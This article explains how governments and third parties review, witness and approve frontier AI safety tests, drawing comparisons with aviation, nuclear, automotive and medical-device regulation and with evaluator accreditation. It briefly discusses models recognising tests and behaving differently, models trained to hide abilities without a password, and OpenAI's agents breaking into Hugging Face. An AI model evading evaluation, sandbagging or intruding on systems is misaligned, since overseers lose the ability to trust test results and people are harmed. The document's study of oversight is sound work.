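# Government and third-party witnessing and approval of frontier AI safety evaluations

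## What it means to review, witness and approve a safety test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to include models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run safety evaluations before release to test what harm a model could do or help someone do, or how well the measures against misuse work. The company usually designs, runs and scores these tests itself, and decides what the scores mean for release. It then publishes a summary, called a system card or model card.

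Outsiders have taken on parts of this work since 2023. The United Kingdom set up the AI Safety Institute, a state body, that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States has a counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio test models by agreement with the developers. An outside evaluator is any person or body, public or private, that does this work and is not part of the company that built the model. Outside evaluators do very different things, but people call nearly all of it "audit" or "testing". Reading a developer's report does not give an evaluator the same basis for vouching for a model as working with it for a month.

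### What a safety evaluation consists of

An evaluation starts with a description of a threat: who might use the model to do harm, how, and which step the model would make easier. The threat might be an inexperienced attacker who wants to break into a power company's network. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls describing a threat this way risk modelling, and the institute thinks nobody can turn test scores into an assessment of risk without it.

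Evaluators cannot have a model attack a real power company, so they need tasks that stand in for the threat. In cybersecurity, a common task is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model gets access to a practice computer system and has to find a "flag" hidden in it. A program can score the attempt automatically. Slower methods include having experts probe a model by hand, sometimes for days, and comparing people who have the model with people who have only an internet search. The choice of tasks matters because the institute has found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

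Evaluators rarely test a model on its own. They usually test it with a system prompt that contains standing instructions, tools such as a browser or a command line, and software that calls the model repeatedly and feeds the results back to it. Developers also add safeguards. They train the model to refuse some requests, use classifiers to screen requests and answers, and check who holds an account. Testing with the safeguards off measures what the model can do, while testing with them on measures what a user could get out of it without bypassing them.

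Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into getting a model to show the most it can do. They reword prompts, let the model reason for longer, give it better tools, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. Too little effort produces a low score, which is easily mistaken for safety. Evaluators can also inflate the score by tuning prompts on the same tasks that produce it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends, as a starting point, tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and reporting results only from the other 20 to 30%. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

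The score is usually the share of tasks that the model completes, but it doesn't show choices such as how many attempts the model had at each task. If evaluators count a task as solved when any of ten independent tries succeeds, a model with a 10% chance of success on each try will solve the task about 65% of the time.

The last element is the threshold, the score at which somebody has to act. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a capability threshold at the point where access to the model would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Turning that into a number takes judgement. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses a running example in which the danger level is a system whose code can spread through a network and cause damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time, though one could argue for 5% or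 20%. The AI Security Institute aims to define in advance which results count as above the threshold, which at least prevents anyone from changing it after seeing the score.

### Four kinds of oversight

Older industries classify checks separately by who does them and by what they involve. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, sorts audits by who conducts them: the organisation itself (first party), someone with an interest in it, such as a customer (second party), or an independent body (third party). ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for checking products, treats testing, inspection, verification and certification as separate functions, according to the British standards body BSI. A company can test or inspect its own product, but certification by definition comes from a third party. The standard's contents list, published by the German standards body DIN, has separate chapters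 for "selection and determination", roughly the gathering of evidence, and "review, decision and attestation". For frontier models, most checking falls into four functions.

Design review means examining the safety argument and the test plan before anyone runs the tests. The reviewer asks whether the tasks represent the threat, whether the planned elicitation is serious, and what result would change the developer's mind. Only at this stage can someone catch a badly conceived test before effort goes into running it. A witness could watch a pointless test and find nothing wrong with how the developer ran it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes something close to a design review. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst case. Few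 outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such work, so OpenAI instead asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. By its own account, it changed the final procedure in response. A design reviewer cannot know whether the developer then follows the plan.

Witnessing means observing the developer's own test, live or through protected records, to confirm that the developer ran it as agreed. A witness can notice that the developer threw away a run, changed the model version halfway or allowed fewer attempts than it had promised. But the witness doesn't evaluate the test's design, so a test can be run as agreed and still be weak because the plan called for weak elicitation.

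Witnessing a test differs from auditing paperwork, which means checking that a developer's documents are complete and consistent. (Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for something much deeper, with secure access to non-public information.) *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting published test results in one format, acknowledges that a report can score well on completeness and still omit information that exists only in process records. Those records include full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and actions in the test environment. The International Network advises evaluators to keep all of these logs and to label each run as debugging, development or final. A witness who has the logs, and good reason to think that nobody has edited them, can count all the runs, including any that the developer left out of the final report.

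In independent testing, the outside evaluator runs its own tests, which can reveal dangers the developer never thought to look for and results that don't hold up when someone else sets up the experiment. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American government institutes have found safety problems this way that developers then fixed before release. Testers often have too little time. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test its Astra model but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and it reduced the scope of its assessment. The voluntary standard AEF-1 says 20 or more are often necessary. A clean result from four days of testing is useful, but it is weak evidence that a danger is absent. Independent testers also learn little about the developer's own figures unless they repeat the same test on the same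 configuration. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have mostly worked through external interfaces before release. Both that paper and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argue for evaluators who work inside the company with an employee's access.

Approval is a decision, by a body with power over a model's release, that the model may be released, with or without conditions. Nuclear inspectors have hold points, where work must stop until they sign off, and aviation authorities issue type certificates for aircraft designs. Of the four roles, only the approver can delay a release because of a bad finding. But approval adds no evidence, so an approver who sees only the developer's summary is relying on the developer's word.

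Much of what governments have done so far is advisory. The AI Safety Institute (2024) stated that it was not a regulator, that it did not aim to designate any system "safe", and that it was not responsible for release decisions. A developer could release a model even after the institute reported a worrying result. A government can test a model for months and still have only an advisory role. An official threshold does not by itself give anyone the power to refuse a release. In the United States, for example, the classified threshold of cyber capability in Executive Order 14409 determines only which models the order covers.

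### Why the developer's own report may not be enough

A frontier developer judges whether its own product is too risky to sell while also trying to move fast and hold its place in the market. Brundage and colleagues describe how this can put pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also describe groupthink, in which close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, and which can happen without any commercial motive.

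A developer can mislead readers without stating anything false by choosing which results to report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, give the example of a developer that publishes only results obtained with safeguards on. This makes the model appear less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. They also cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show that companies have done such things under commercial pressure. They are not evidence that AI developers have faked safety results, and McCaslin and colleagues do not claim that developers have. The nearest AI examples they cite concern ordinary performance benchmarks, where companies have tested several variants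 of a model to get a good score or compared it with rivals' outdated results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) treats selective disclosure as a general weakness of self-reporting and suggests third-party audits as one remedy.

Honest error may well be the more common problem. The International Network lists many ways a test can go wrong by accident. A model may find a solution file left in the test environment and get credit for tasks it didn't solve. It may refuse a task in a way that the grader counts as inability. The company hosting the model may serve it in a degraded state, with a shorter context window or lower numerical precision. The last two errors lower the score, which is the dangerous direction in a safety test, because the model then looks harmless and nobody has an obvious reason to check the result.

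A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave differently as a result. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Outside evaluators face the same difficulty, along with pressures of their own. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

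### An invented case

Suppose that a developer is about to release a model and makes one claim about it: with its safeguards on, the model completes at most 10% of 200 hard cyber tasks. That allows for 20 completed tasks. The checklist of McCaslin and colleagues comes from chemistry and biology, but most of it carries over, and together with the problems above it suggests what an outsider would need to know before believing the claim:

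- which attacker the tasks stand for, and why 10% is tolerable when some higher figure would not be
- what the 200 tasks are, who wrote them, what makes them hard, and whether the model met any of them in training
- whether the tasks that the model did complete cluster in one kind of attack
- the exact version of the model, its system prompt, its tools and its computing budget
- which safeguards were on, how hard anyone tried to get past them, and what the model scores with them off
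- how much elicitation the developer did, how many attempts the model had at each task, and whether one success was enough
- who or what graded the answers, and whether a person read the transcripts for cheating, refusals and signs that the model recognised a test
- how many full runs took place, and what happened in the ones that the developer did not report
- what result would have made the developer withdraw the claim, and whether it wrote that down beforehand

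A design reviewer could assess the first two items and the last. A witness could confirm the number of runs. Somebody independent probably has to attack the safeguards to find out how well they hold. Whoever has the power of approval, if anyone does, would decide whether a model that can do 20 of these tasks should go on sale.

Good answers to all of this would still leave some statistical doubt. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government department ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range that allows for a different draw of similar questions, is 74% to 89%. A similar calculation for 20 tasks completed out of 200 gives roughly 7% to 15%. So if the developer means "at most 10% of tasks like these", a score of exactly 10% does not support the claim. The model would have to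 complete 11 tasks or fewer for the whole interval to fall below 10%. If the developer means only these 200 tasks on that one occasion, 20 completed tasks do support the claim, but it is a much less interesting claim. The interval also accounts only for chance in which tasks were drawn. A grader that misses correct solutions would shift the whole range without widening it.

The central difficulty is that the system tested can differ from the one in use a week later. Within a week of the outsider getting satisfactory answers, the developer may have updated the weights, rewritten the system prompt, connected the model to a new tool or loosened a classifier that was blocking too many paying customers, all under the same product name. In the invented case, the 10% would then be an accurate figure for a configuration that no customer is using. The AI Security Institute counts significant updates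 and new tools among the changes that call for fresh testing. It also includes changes outside the developer's control, such as a third party publishing better software for running the model as an agent or a new way around its safeguards, which make the model more dangerous even if the developer has changed nothing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

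## How aircraft, nuclear, car and medical device regulators do it

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and medical devices approve products they could not fully test on their own. They split the work with manufacturers in different ways, and each has had to decide what happens when a product changes after approval. Aircraft certification is the broadest of the four, because one agency reviews the plan, inspects the test specimen, watches the tests and signs the certificate.

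### Certifying an aircraft design

In the United States that agency is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its type certificate approves a design, while separate certificates cover the factory and each individual aircraft. The steps below follow the FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the current edition of its instructions to staff. The landing gear of a new airliner illustrates them. US rules require the gear to survive a drop test that simulates touching down at 12 feet (about 3.7 metres) per second, a far harder landing than passengers normally experience.

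The manufacturer starts by writing a certification plan. It describes the design, lists the rules the aircraft has to meet, and explains how the company will show compliance with each one, whether by ground test, flight test, analysis, or similarity to something the FAA has already approved. If the existing rules don't cover a new feature, the FAA can write special conditions for it. A complicated project may begin with gaps in the plan, but the company has to fill them before the testing phase. Before FAA staff approve a test plan or witness a test, they should satisfy themselves that the results would show compliance if the company carried out the certification plan successfully.

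Each test then needs its own plan. For the drop test, the company would describe the gear and the rig, how it will calibrate the instruments, each step of the procedure, and what counts as a pass or fail. An FAA engineer or pilot approves the plan before the test.

The next step is the conformity inspection, which has no obvious equivalent in most AI testing. An inspector compares the gear and the test rig with the drawings and the test plan. The company must first check the whole test specimen and sign a statement that it conforms to the design. The FAA then checks the features that its engineers consider critical to the result. For example, if the design allows a gear leg to vary slightly in thickness, a thick leg could pass where a thin one would break, so an engineer can ask the inspector to check the thickness. For installed equipment, the inspector also verifies serial numbers and software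 versions. No official test may start until the inspection has succeeded, because the FAA reasons that nobody can determine whether flight-test data are valid if the test aircraft did not represent the design.

On the day of the test, the witness checks that the company follows the approved procedure and that the instruments appear to be recording valid data. If the test is long, the witness can attend only the most critical parts and examine the specimen afterwards. The witness then signs a record of the results, decisions and any recommendations. This record goes into the company's test report but does not replace it.

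For flight tests, the company usually flies first and reports the results, and the FAA then chooses which tests its own pilots will repeat. It uses that sample to validate the company's full set of results. During these flights, the inspectors and flight-test staff also need an agreed way to report daily changes to the aircraft, since a company may adjust a prototype between flights.

The FAA distinguishes between generating data, showing compliance and finding compliance. A drop test of landing gear generates data. The company shows compliance when it writes a report explaining why the data prove that the gear meets the rule. The FAA finds compliance when it accepts that explanation. If the company reuses the same gear on a heavier aircraft, the old data are still valid but may no longer prove compliance, so the company has to make the argument again.

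The FAA issues the certificate only after the company has shown that the design complies and the FAA has found that it does. The FAA must also find that the design has no unsafe features, so an aircraft could pass every listed test and still fail to get a certificate. The certificate includes the operating limits, any other conditions, and the drawings and specifications that define the design. A major change to the design goes through the same basic process again. Minor changes get less scrutiny, so how closely a change is reviewed depends heavily on who classifies it and what that person knows about it.

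### Company staff who act for the regulator

FAA employees do only part of this work. The agency tells its staff that heavy workloads limit them to "a small fraction of the whole". The FAA authorises designees, many of whom work for the manufacturer, to inspect specimens, witness tests and make findings on its behalf. A large company can also hold an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a unit inside the company carry out FAA functions.

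FAA staff leave some findings entirely to the designee, may review others, and make the rest themselves, particularly where a decision is critical to safety or the method is unusual. They also consider how much confidence they have in the company, and should supervise an inexperienced designee more closely. The FAA tells the company which findings it has reserved for itself, but its staff should not reveal which delegated findings they plan to check. The agency treats these plans as internal, and keeping them private also gives designees a reason to be careful with every finding.

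Delegation gives the regulator access to people who know the design far better than an outsider could. But the company whose deadline they may have to delay also employs their colleagues and decides their pay and promotions. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020) cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the responding staff who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. The survey covers one company at one time, and perceived pressure does not prove that anyone made a false finding, but it does show that formal authority from a regulator had not removed the conflict.

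### Hold points and witness points

Nuclear quality assurance is more explicit about when somebody can stop the work. The main US rules are the *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* in the Code of Federal Regulations, usually known as Appendix B to Part 50. Criterion X, on inspection, requires someone other than the person who did the work to inspect it. It also provides for mandatory hold points, which the organisation marks in its documents in advance. Work may not continue past a hold point without the designated representative's consent.

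A witness point is weaker than a hold point. The supplier tells the inspector when the work will happen, and the inspector can come and watch. If the inspector doesn't turn up after the agreed notice, the supplier can go ahead. The term is common in inspection plans that buyers agree with suppliers, although Criterion X mentions only hold points.

The choice between a hold point and a witness point usually depends on whether anyone can inspect the work later. An inspector can't check the position of steel reinforcement once a contractor has poured concrete over it, so a hold point before the pour makes sense. A witness point is more reasonable for a factory test of a pump, because the supplier can repeat the test if the inspector misses it. Hold points can also be expensive, since a late inspector can leave a whole crew idle, and a plan with too many of them creates pressure to sign quickly.

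Under Criterion X, the person who signs at a hold point represents not the government but the applicant, which is the company seeking permission to build or run the plant. The hold point mainly gives that company control over its contractors and its own workers. Appendix B tries to protect the people who do this checking by requiring that they have enough authority, and enough independence from cost and schedule, to put safety first.

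The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a smaller number of large decisions for itself. At Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, the operator could not load fuel until the commission found, in August 2022, that the plant met acceptance criteria written into its licence a decade earlier. The government could therefore stop the project without having its inspectors sign every weld.

Criterion X also covers cases where inspecting the finished item is impossible or would do harm. The company must then monitor the methods, equipment and people that produce it. Regulators of software rely heavily on this idea. (The nuclear rules are changing as well: on 8 June 2026 the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the government's online text of Part 50, carried notices of further amendments.)

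### Reviewing aircraft software in stages

An inspector can measure a landing gear leg, but can't tell whether a program is correct by looking at the chip it runs on. Testing helps, but software can handle thousands of inputs properly and fail on the next one. Aviation regulators therefore also examine how the company wrote and checked the program. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011 and which the FAA accepts as one way of showing compliance.

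DO-178C bases the amount of checking on what a software failure could do. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure is Level A and gets the strictest checking. Level C covers "major" failures, and Level E covers failures with no effect on safety. The company has to categorize the hazard correctly before it knows how much checking the software needs, so a mistake in the category weakens all the later checking.

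Reviewers from the FAA, or designees acting for it, typically review software at four stages. They first review the plans, ideally before the company has written much code. During development, they check that the company can trace each requirement to code and each piece of code back to a requirement. They later examine the tests, and at the end they check the open problems and the list of exact files and versions in the final product. The early reviews catch problems while they are easier to fix, and the last one ties the evidence to the software that will go on the aircraft.

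The Level A standard for test coverage shows how detailed the requirements are. For example, a program might sound an alarm if the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up. Testing it with both conditions true and then both false would make the alarm go on and off, but would not show that each condition matters. The company also has to show that changing either the height or the gear alone can change the result. Three tests do this: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down.

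When the company changes the software, it has to analyse what the change affects and repeat the relevant checks. This works because engineers can trace a requirement through the code to a test, although they may still miss an effect.

### Approving the update process for cars

Cars pose a different problem, because a manufacturer can send new software to millions of vehicles it has already sold. UN Regulation 156 came into force in January 2021 under UNECE, the UN body whose vehicle rules apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other places. Under the regulation, the approval authority checks both the company's system for managing updates and the vehicle type that will receive them.

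For the first, the authority or a technical service working for it audits the manufacturer's procedures. The company has to show that it can identify every software version, work out which vehicles an update suits, check compatibility with other systems and protect the update from tampering. It also has to assess whether the update affects anything an authority has approved, and record that assessment. If the company passes, it gets a certificate that lasts up to three years. It then submits a vehicle representing the type for approval tests. The vehicle must, for instance, be able to return to the old version or go into a safe state if an over-the-air update fails halfway through.

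Manufacturers track approved software with a Regulation X Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so the identifier for steering software is R79SWIN. According to UL, a testing and certification company, the identifier represents the software relevant to the type approval. An inspector can use it to look up which versions should be on a vehicle and compare them with the versions installed.

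According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer has to assess whether each update affects an existing approval or requires an extension. An update to the music player normally would not, but a change to how strongly the car brakes might, and the manufacturer would then have to notify the approval authority. The authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for more evidence and tests. It does not see every update in advance, so it relies on the manufacturer to recognise the important ones and on audits to check how well the manufacturer does this.

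Although the regulation was written specifically for software updates, its details were still changing in 2026. The first series of amendments raised questions about when a manufacturer must assign an identifier and what the identifier should cover. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a page on a site that collects vehicle regulations, summarises one interpretation put to the responsible UN group, that every type approval assessed during an update would need its own identifier unless the manufacturer planned no software updates for that system.

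### Approving future changes to a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further by allowing a manufacturer to get approval for certain changes before making them. A company selling software that uses AI to read scans or monitor patients may want to retrain it regularly. If the retraining could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, each new version would normally need a new submission. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the company can instead include a plan describing the changes in its original submission, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

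The plan has a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The details below come from the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), an earlier edition with the same structure. The description of modifications sets out the specific changes and the performance the company expects from them. "We will improve the model" would not be enough. The protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and how the protocol's tests would address the risks.

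Suppose hospital software warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. Its authorised plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the new version still catches at least as many real emergencies on an independent set of patient records. The company can release a version that meets this condition without asking the FDA again, but it cannot release one under the plan that misses more emergencies, even if that version raises fewer false alarms. If the company discovers that the model can also predict emergencies an hour ahead and wants to sell this as a new function, it would probably need a new submission, because the FDA never reviewed that use.

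The FDA wants the test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from different sites, to guard against a model that has learned patterns specific to one hospital. The agency also recommends that the label tell users about the plan, since an update may change how the device performs or how they should use it.

A manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which is illegal and can lead to seizure or an injunction. The guidance also explains when a change still triggers a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan therefore moves the FDA's decision earlier. Afterwards, the agency depends on the company to run its own protocol honestly, unless an inspection or a complaint gives it reason to investigate.

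Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare its new product with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a company could compare each product with a slightly altered predecessor and eventually sell one very different from anything the FDA had examined. The altered version can serve as a comparison only after the FDA has cleared it separately.

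### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the design in 2017. The MAX was a new version of an older aircraft, and its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, according to evidence published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

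Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. SCSC's *Safety Systems* (2021), the newsletter of a British safety engineers' club, reports that this limit helped to justify rating a failure as only "major". Boeing also expected pilots to recognise such a failure quickly and deal with it. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, so the total movement could exceed 2.5 degrees.

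The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision to MCAS but key certification engineers did not. The inspector general also concluded, in a passage quoted by World of Aviation, that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash. The House Transportation Committee criticised the FAA's oversight of MCAS as fragmented.

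AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the audit found the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The auditors instead blamed inadequate guidance on adding new technology to existing aircraft, poor communication, and weak FAA oversight of the Boeing unit that acted for the agency. They made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them.

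A conformity inspection would not have caught this mistake, because an aircraft whose software could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees matched the final design. Reviewers were judging the design's safety using an analysis that did not match it. Carefully recording which version was tested therefore solves only part of the problem. After a change, somebody also has to check whether the old safety argument still applies to the product.

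The NTSB, the US accident investigator, also examined the assumptions about pilots in Boeing's hazard assessment. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement, but not the faulty sensor that could cause it or the confusing alerts that would come with it. The crews in both accidents faced all three at once. Even if every document had given the correct limit, FAA engineers might have accepted Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react, but telling them about the new, larger limit would have given them a good reason to question that assumption.

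According to the FAA (2020), the original MCAS could activate on bad data from a single sensor. The redesigned version compares data from two sensors, acts only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle, and cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots are unable to counter it with the control column. Boeing and the FAA could work out these fixes because engineers, once they were looking at the right chain of causes, could trace it from sensor to software to tail.

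### What these methods take for granted

All these regulators assume that the design stays fixed or that someone records the changes. A type certificate refers to particular drawings, an RXSWIN to particular software, and an FDA change plan to a set of permitted changes. The 737 MAX shows how much can go wrong when one document isn't updated to match the product. Frontier AI developers could keep equally exact records, at least for the parts they control, though deciding which changes matter is harder.

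The test specimen also has to represent what people will use. One landing gear can represent hundreds because the factory builds them all to the same drawings, within known tolerances. AI models are easier in one respect, because a developer can copy the weights exactly. But the copy represents the product only if its tools and safeguards also match, and a model, unlike landing gear, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

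In each system, the pass criteria are set before the test. The 12 feet per second figure for landing gear is based on long experience of how aircraft land and how metal breaks. The FDA can ask how many emergencies a device misses because hospitals have records of real emergencies. Evaluators can also set a number in advance for a frontier model's dangerous capabilities, but they often have little evidence connecting that number to harm outside the test.

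The last assumption is that the inspector can understand the design well enough to notice what the company has missed. DO-178C depends on engineers who can read the requirements and follow the code. Nobody can do this with a frontier model's billions of weights, none of which corresponds to a written requirement. The FDA's approach is a partial exception. Its reviewers can accept a medical AI model without tracing how each weight contributes to an answer, because they can test the model on representative patients. Such testing is much easier when the device has one job, such as finding a fracture on an X-ray, than when customers can ask it to do almost anything.

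## Choosing and accrediting the outside evaluator

A developer of frontier models can usually choose its evaluator, and often negotiates the terms and pays the fee, whereas an American aircraft manufacturer cannot choose which agency certifies its design. Until September 2026, no US state regulated who could sell an AI audit. The choice of evaluator matters because one without the right skills will miss problems, and one that fears losing the client may understate the problems it finds.

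### The candidates

Different parts of the job need different people. In the invented case of the 200 cyber tasks, judging whether the tasks resemble real attacks requires knowledge of how foreign intelligence services break into networks, much of which is secret. Confirming the number of runs requires someone who will check logs patiently. Finding out whether the model could do better requires specialists in elicitation, who are scarce.

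Government institutes, such as the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, can hire those specialists and show them classified intelligence. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists such intelligence, secure computing and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the things that no private company can replicate. The Institute for Security and Technology argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a government could perhaps assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from nothing. But the federal framework that the institute was reviewing would let a developer release its model if the government missed a deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little effect. A state body also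 does not rely on developers' fees, but it is not independent of ministers, who may want a domestic company to succeed.

Intelligence agencies know the most about real attackers. In the United States, under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) already both sets the classified standard for cyber capability and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that no outside expert can then catch an error. Another difficulty is that an agency that breaks into foreign networks may have its own uses for a model that is good at it.

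The federation proposes that the Department of Defense name some federally funded research and development centres as assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, or the security engineering centre run by the non-profit MITRE. These centres are private organisations, often attached to a university or a non-profit, that work almost entirely for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience of working with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable.

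This proposal deals with the influence of developers' money better than with the problem of the NSA assessing its own work. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so a centre that relies on the department for its budget would be checking one of the department's own agencies, though it could still catch honest mistakes.

Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research have some of the most relevant experience, but they are small and work by invitation. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described that early work as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under non-disclosure agreements, that did not provide meaningful oversight. METR has since taken on more substantial work. In August 2026, at OpenAI's request, two METR employees and a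 contractor helped reconstruct how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

Accounting and consulting firms have far more people and are used to checking whether a company follows its own procedures. Elicitation is a different skill, and some firms have specialist units for it, such as Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Start-ups are growing too, including Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work and went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Even a large firm may struggle to cover every subject, though. Jefferson Public Radio reports that guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues call for experts in subjects from cybersecurity and physical safety to mental health and privacy.

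| Evaluator | Technical skill | Access to secrets | Independence | Capacity | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Strong on testing models | Yes | Takes no developer fees, but answers to ministers | Depends on public budgets | Mostly advisory |
| Intelligence agency | Strong on cyber attacks | Yes | Takes no developer fees, but may want to use the model | Hard to judge from outside | In the US, decides which models the order covers |
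| Federally funded research centre | Strong on cyber and defence | Yes | Takes no developer fees, but depends on its sponsor | Has staff and secure sites already | None |
| Non-profit | Strong on autonomous and deceptive behaviour | Usually no | Varies with its funders, and needs developers' goodwill | Often a few dozen people | None |
| Commercial auditor | Strong on procedures, uneven on models | Some firms | The developer is usually the client | Largest | None |

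For the cyber claim, it is probably best for a cleared government team to judge the tasks and a non-profit or commercial firm to check the runs. The developer would then have to give several organisations access, and somebody would have to combine their findings.

### Who checks the checker

In older industries, accreditation bodies help buyers judge whether a testing laboratory is competent. An accreditation body sends assessors to examine the laboratory's methods, records and staff and to watch it work. It then accredits the laboratory for specific activities, so accreditation for measuring lead in drinking water doesn't cover crash-testing cars. Britain has one national accreditation body, UKAS, while the United States has several. Accreditation bodies also review one another under international agreements.

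Accreditation bodies assess evaluators against international standards, and the right standard depends on what the evaluator does. ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, which is the closest match to witnessing a developer's test. ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories, so it would apply to an evaluator that runs its own tests. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products.

Many of the requirements would suit AI evaluators with little change. All three standards require impartiality, competent staff, confidentiality and good records. Under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, no inspection body may pay its inspectors in a way that influences their results, and a body in the most independent category, Type A, cannot have designed, made or supplied the thing it inspects. An evaluator that had helped design a developer's classifiers therefore could not inspect them as a Type A body. ISO/IEC 17065 requires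 that the person who decides on a certificate took no part in the evaluation. It also requires the certified company to report changes that may affect whether the product still complies, which would be useful for a model whose system prompt can change overnight.

The technical parts of ISO/IEC 17025 are much harder to apply to AI evaluations. A laboratory has to show that its method measures what it is supposed to measure, estimate the uncertainty, link its measurements to an agreed reference, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. This is routine for lead in water, because the laboratory can buy a sample with a known concentration and see how close its measurement gets. An AI evaluator can't check its method this way, because there is no model with a known level of danger to test it on.

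Evaluators could already do parts of this. Five of them could test the same saved version of a model, with the same tools and computing budget, and compare scores. If the scores differed widely, at least some of the evaluators would be doing something wrong. If the scores agreed, that would show that the method was consistent, but not that a high score predicts real attacks. Researchers have also trained models to hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password. An accreditation body could give an evaluator such a model without the password and check whether the evaluator finds the ability. This would test elicitation skill fairly directly, although an ability hidden through training may be easier or harder to find than one a model hides for other reasons.

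A certifier needs a written requirement to compare the product with, and "safe enough to release" is too vague to be one. The certifier could certify something narrower, such as that the developer followed its own published safety framework. But because the developer wrote the framework, the public could learn very little from an accurate certificate about how dangerous the product is.

Accreditation for witnessing could come first, because whether the developer ran the agreed test on the agreed version has a definite answer. ISO/IEC 17020 also allows for professional judgement where the requirements are general. Accreditation for testing could start with a few well-defined tests and add more later. The risk is that customers and politicians would treat accreditation for those few tests as approval of everything else the evaluator does.

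### What the state laws require

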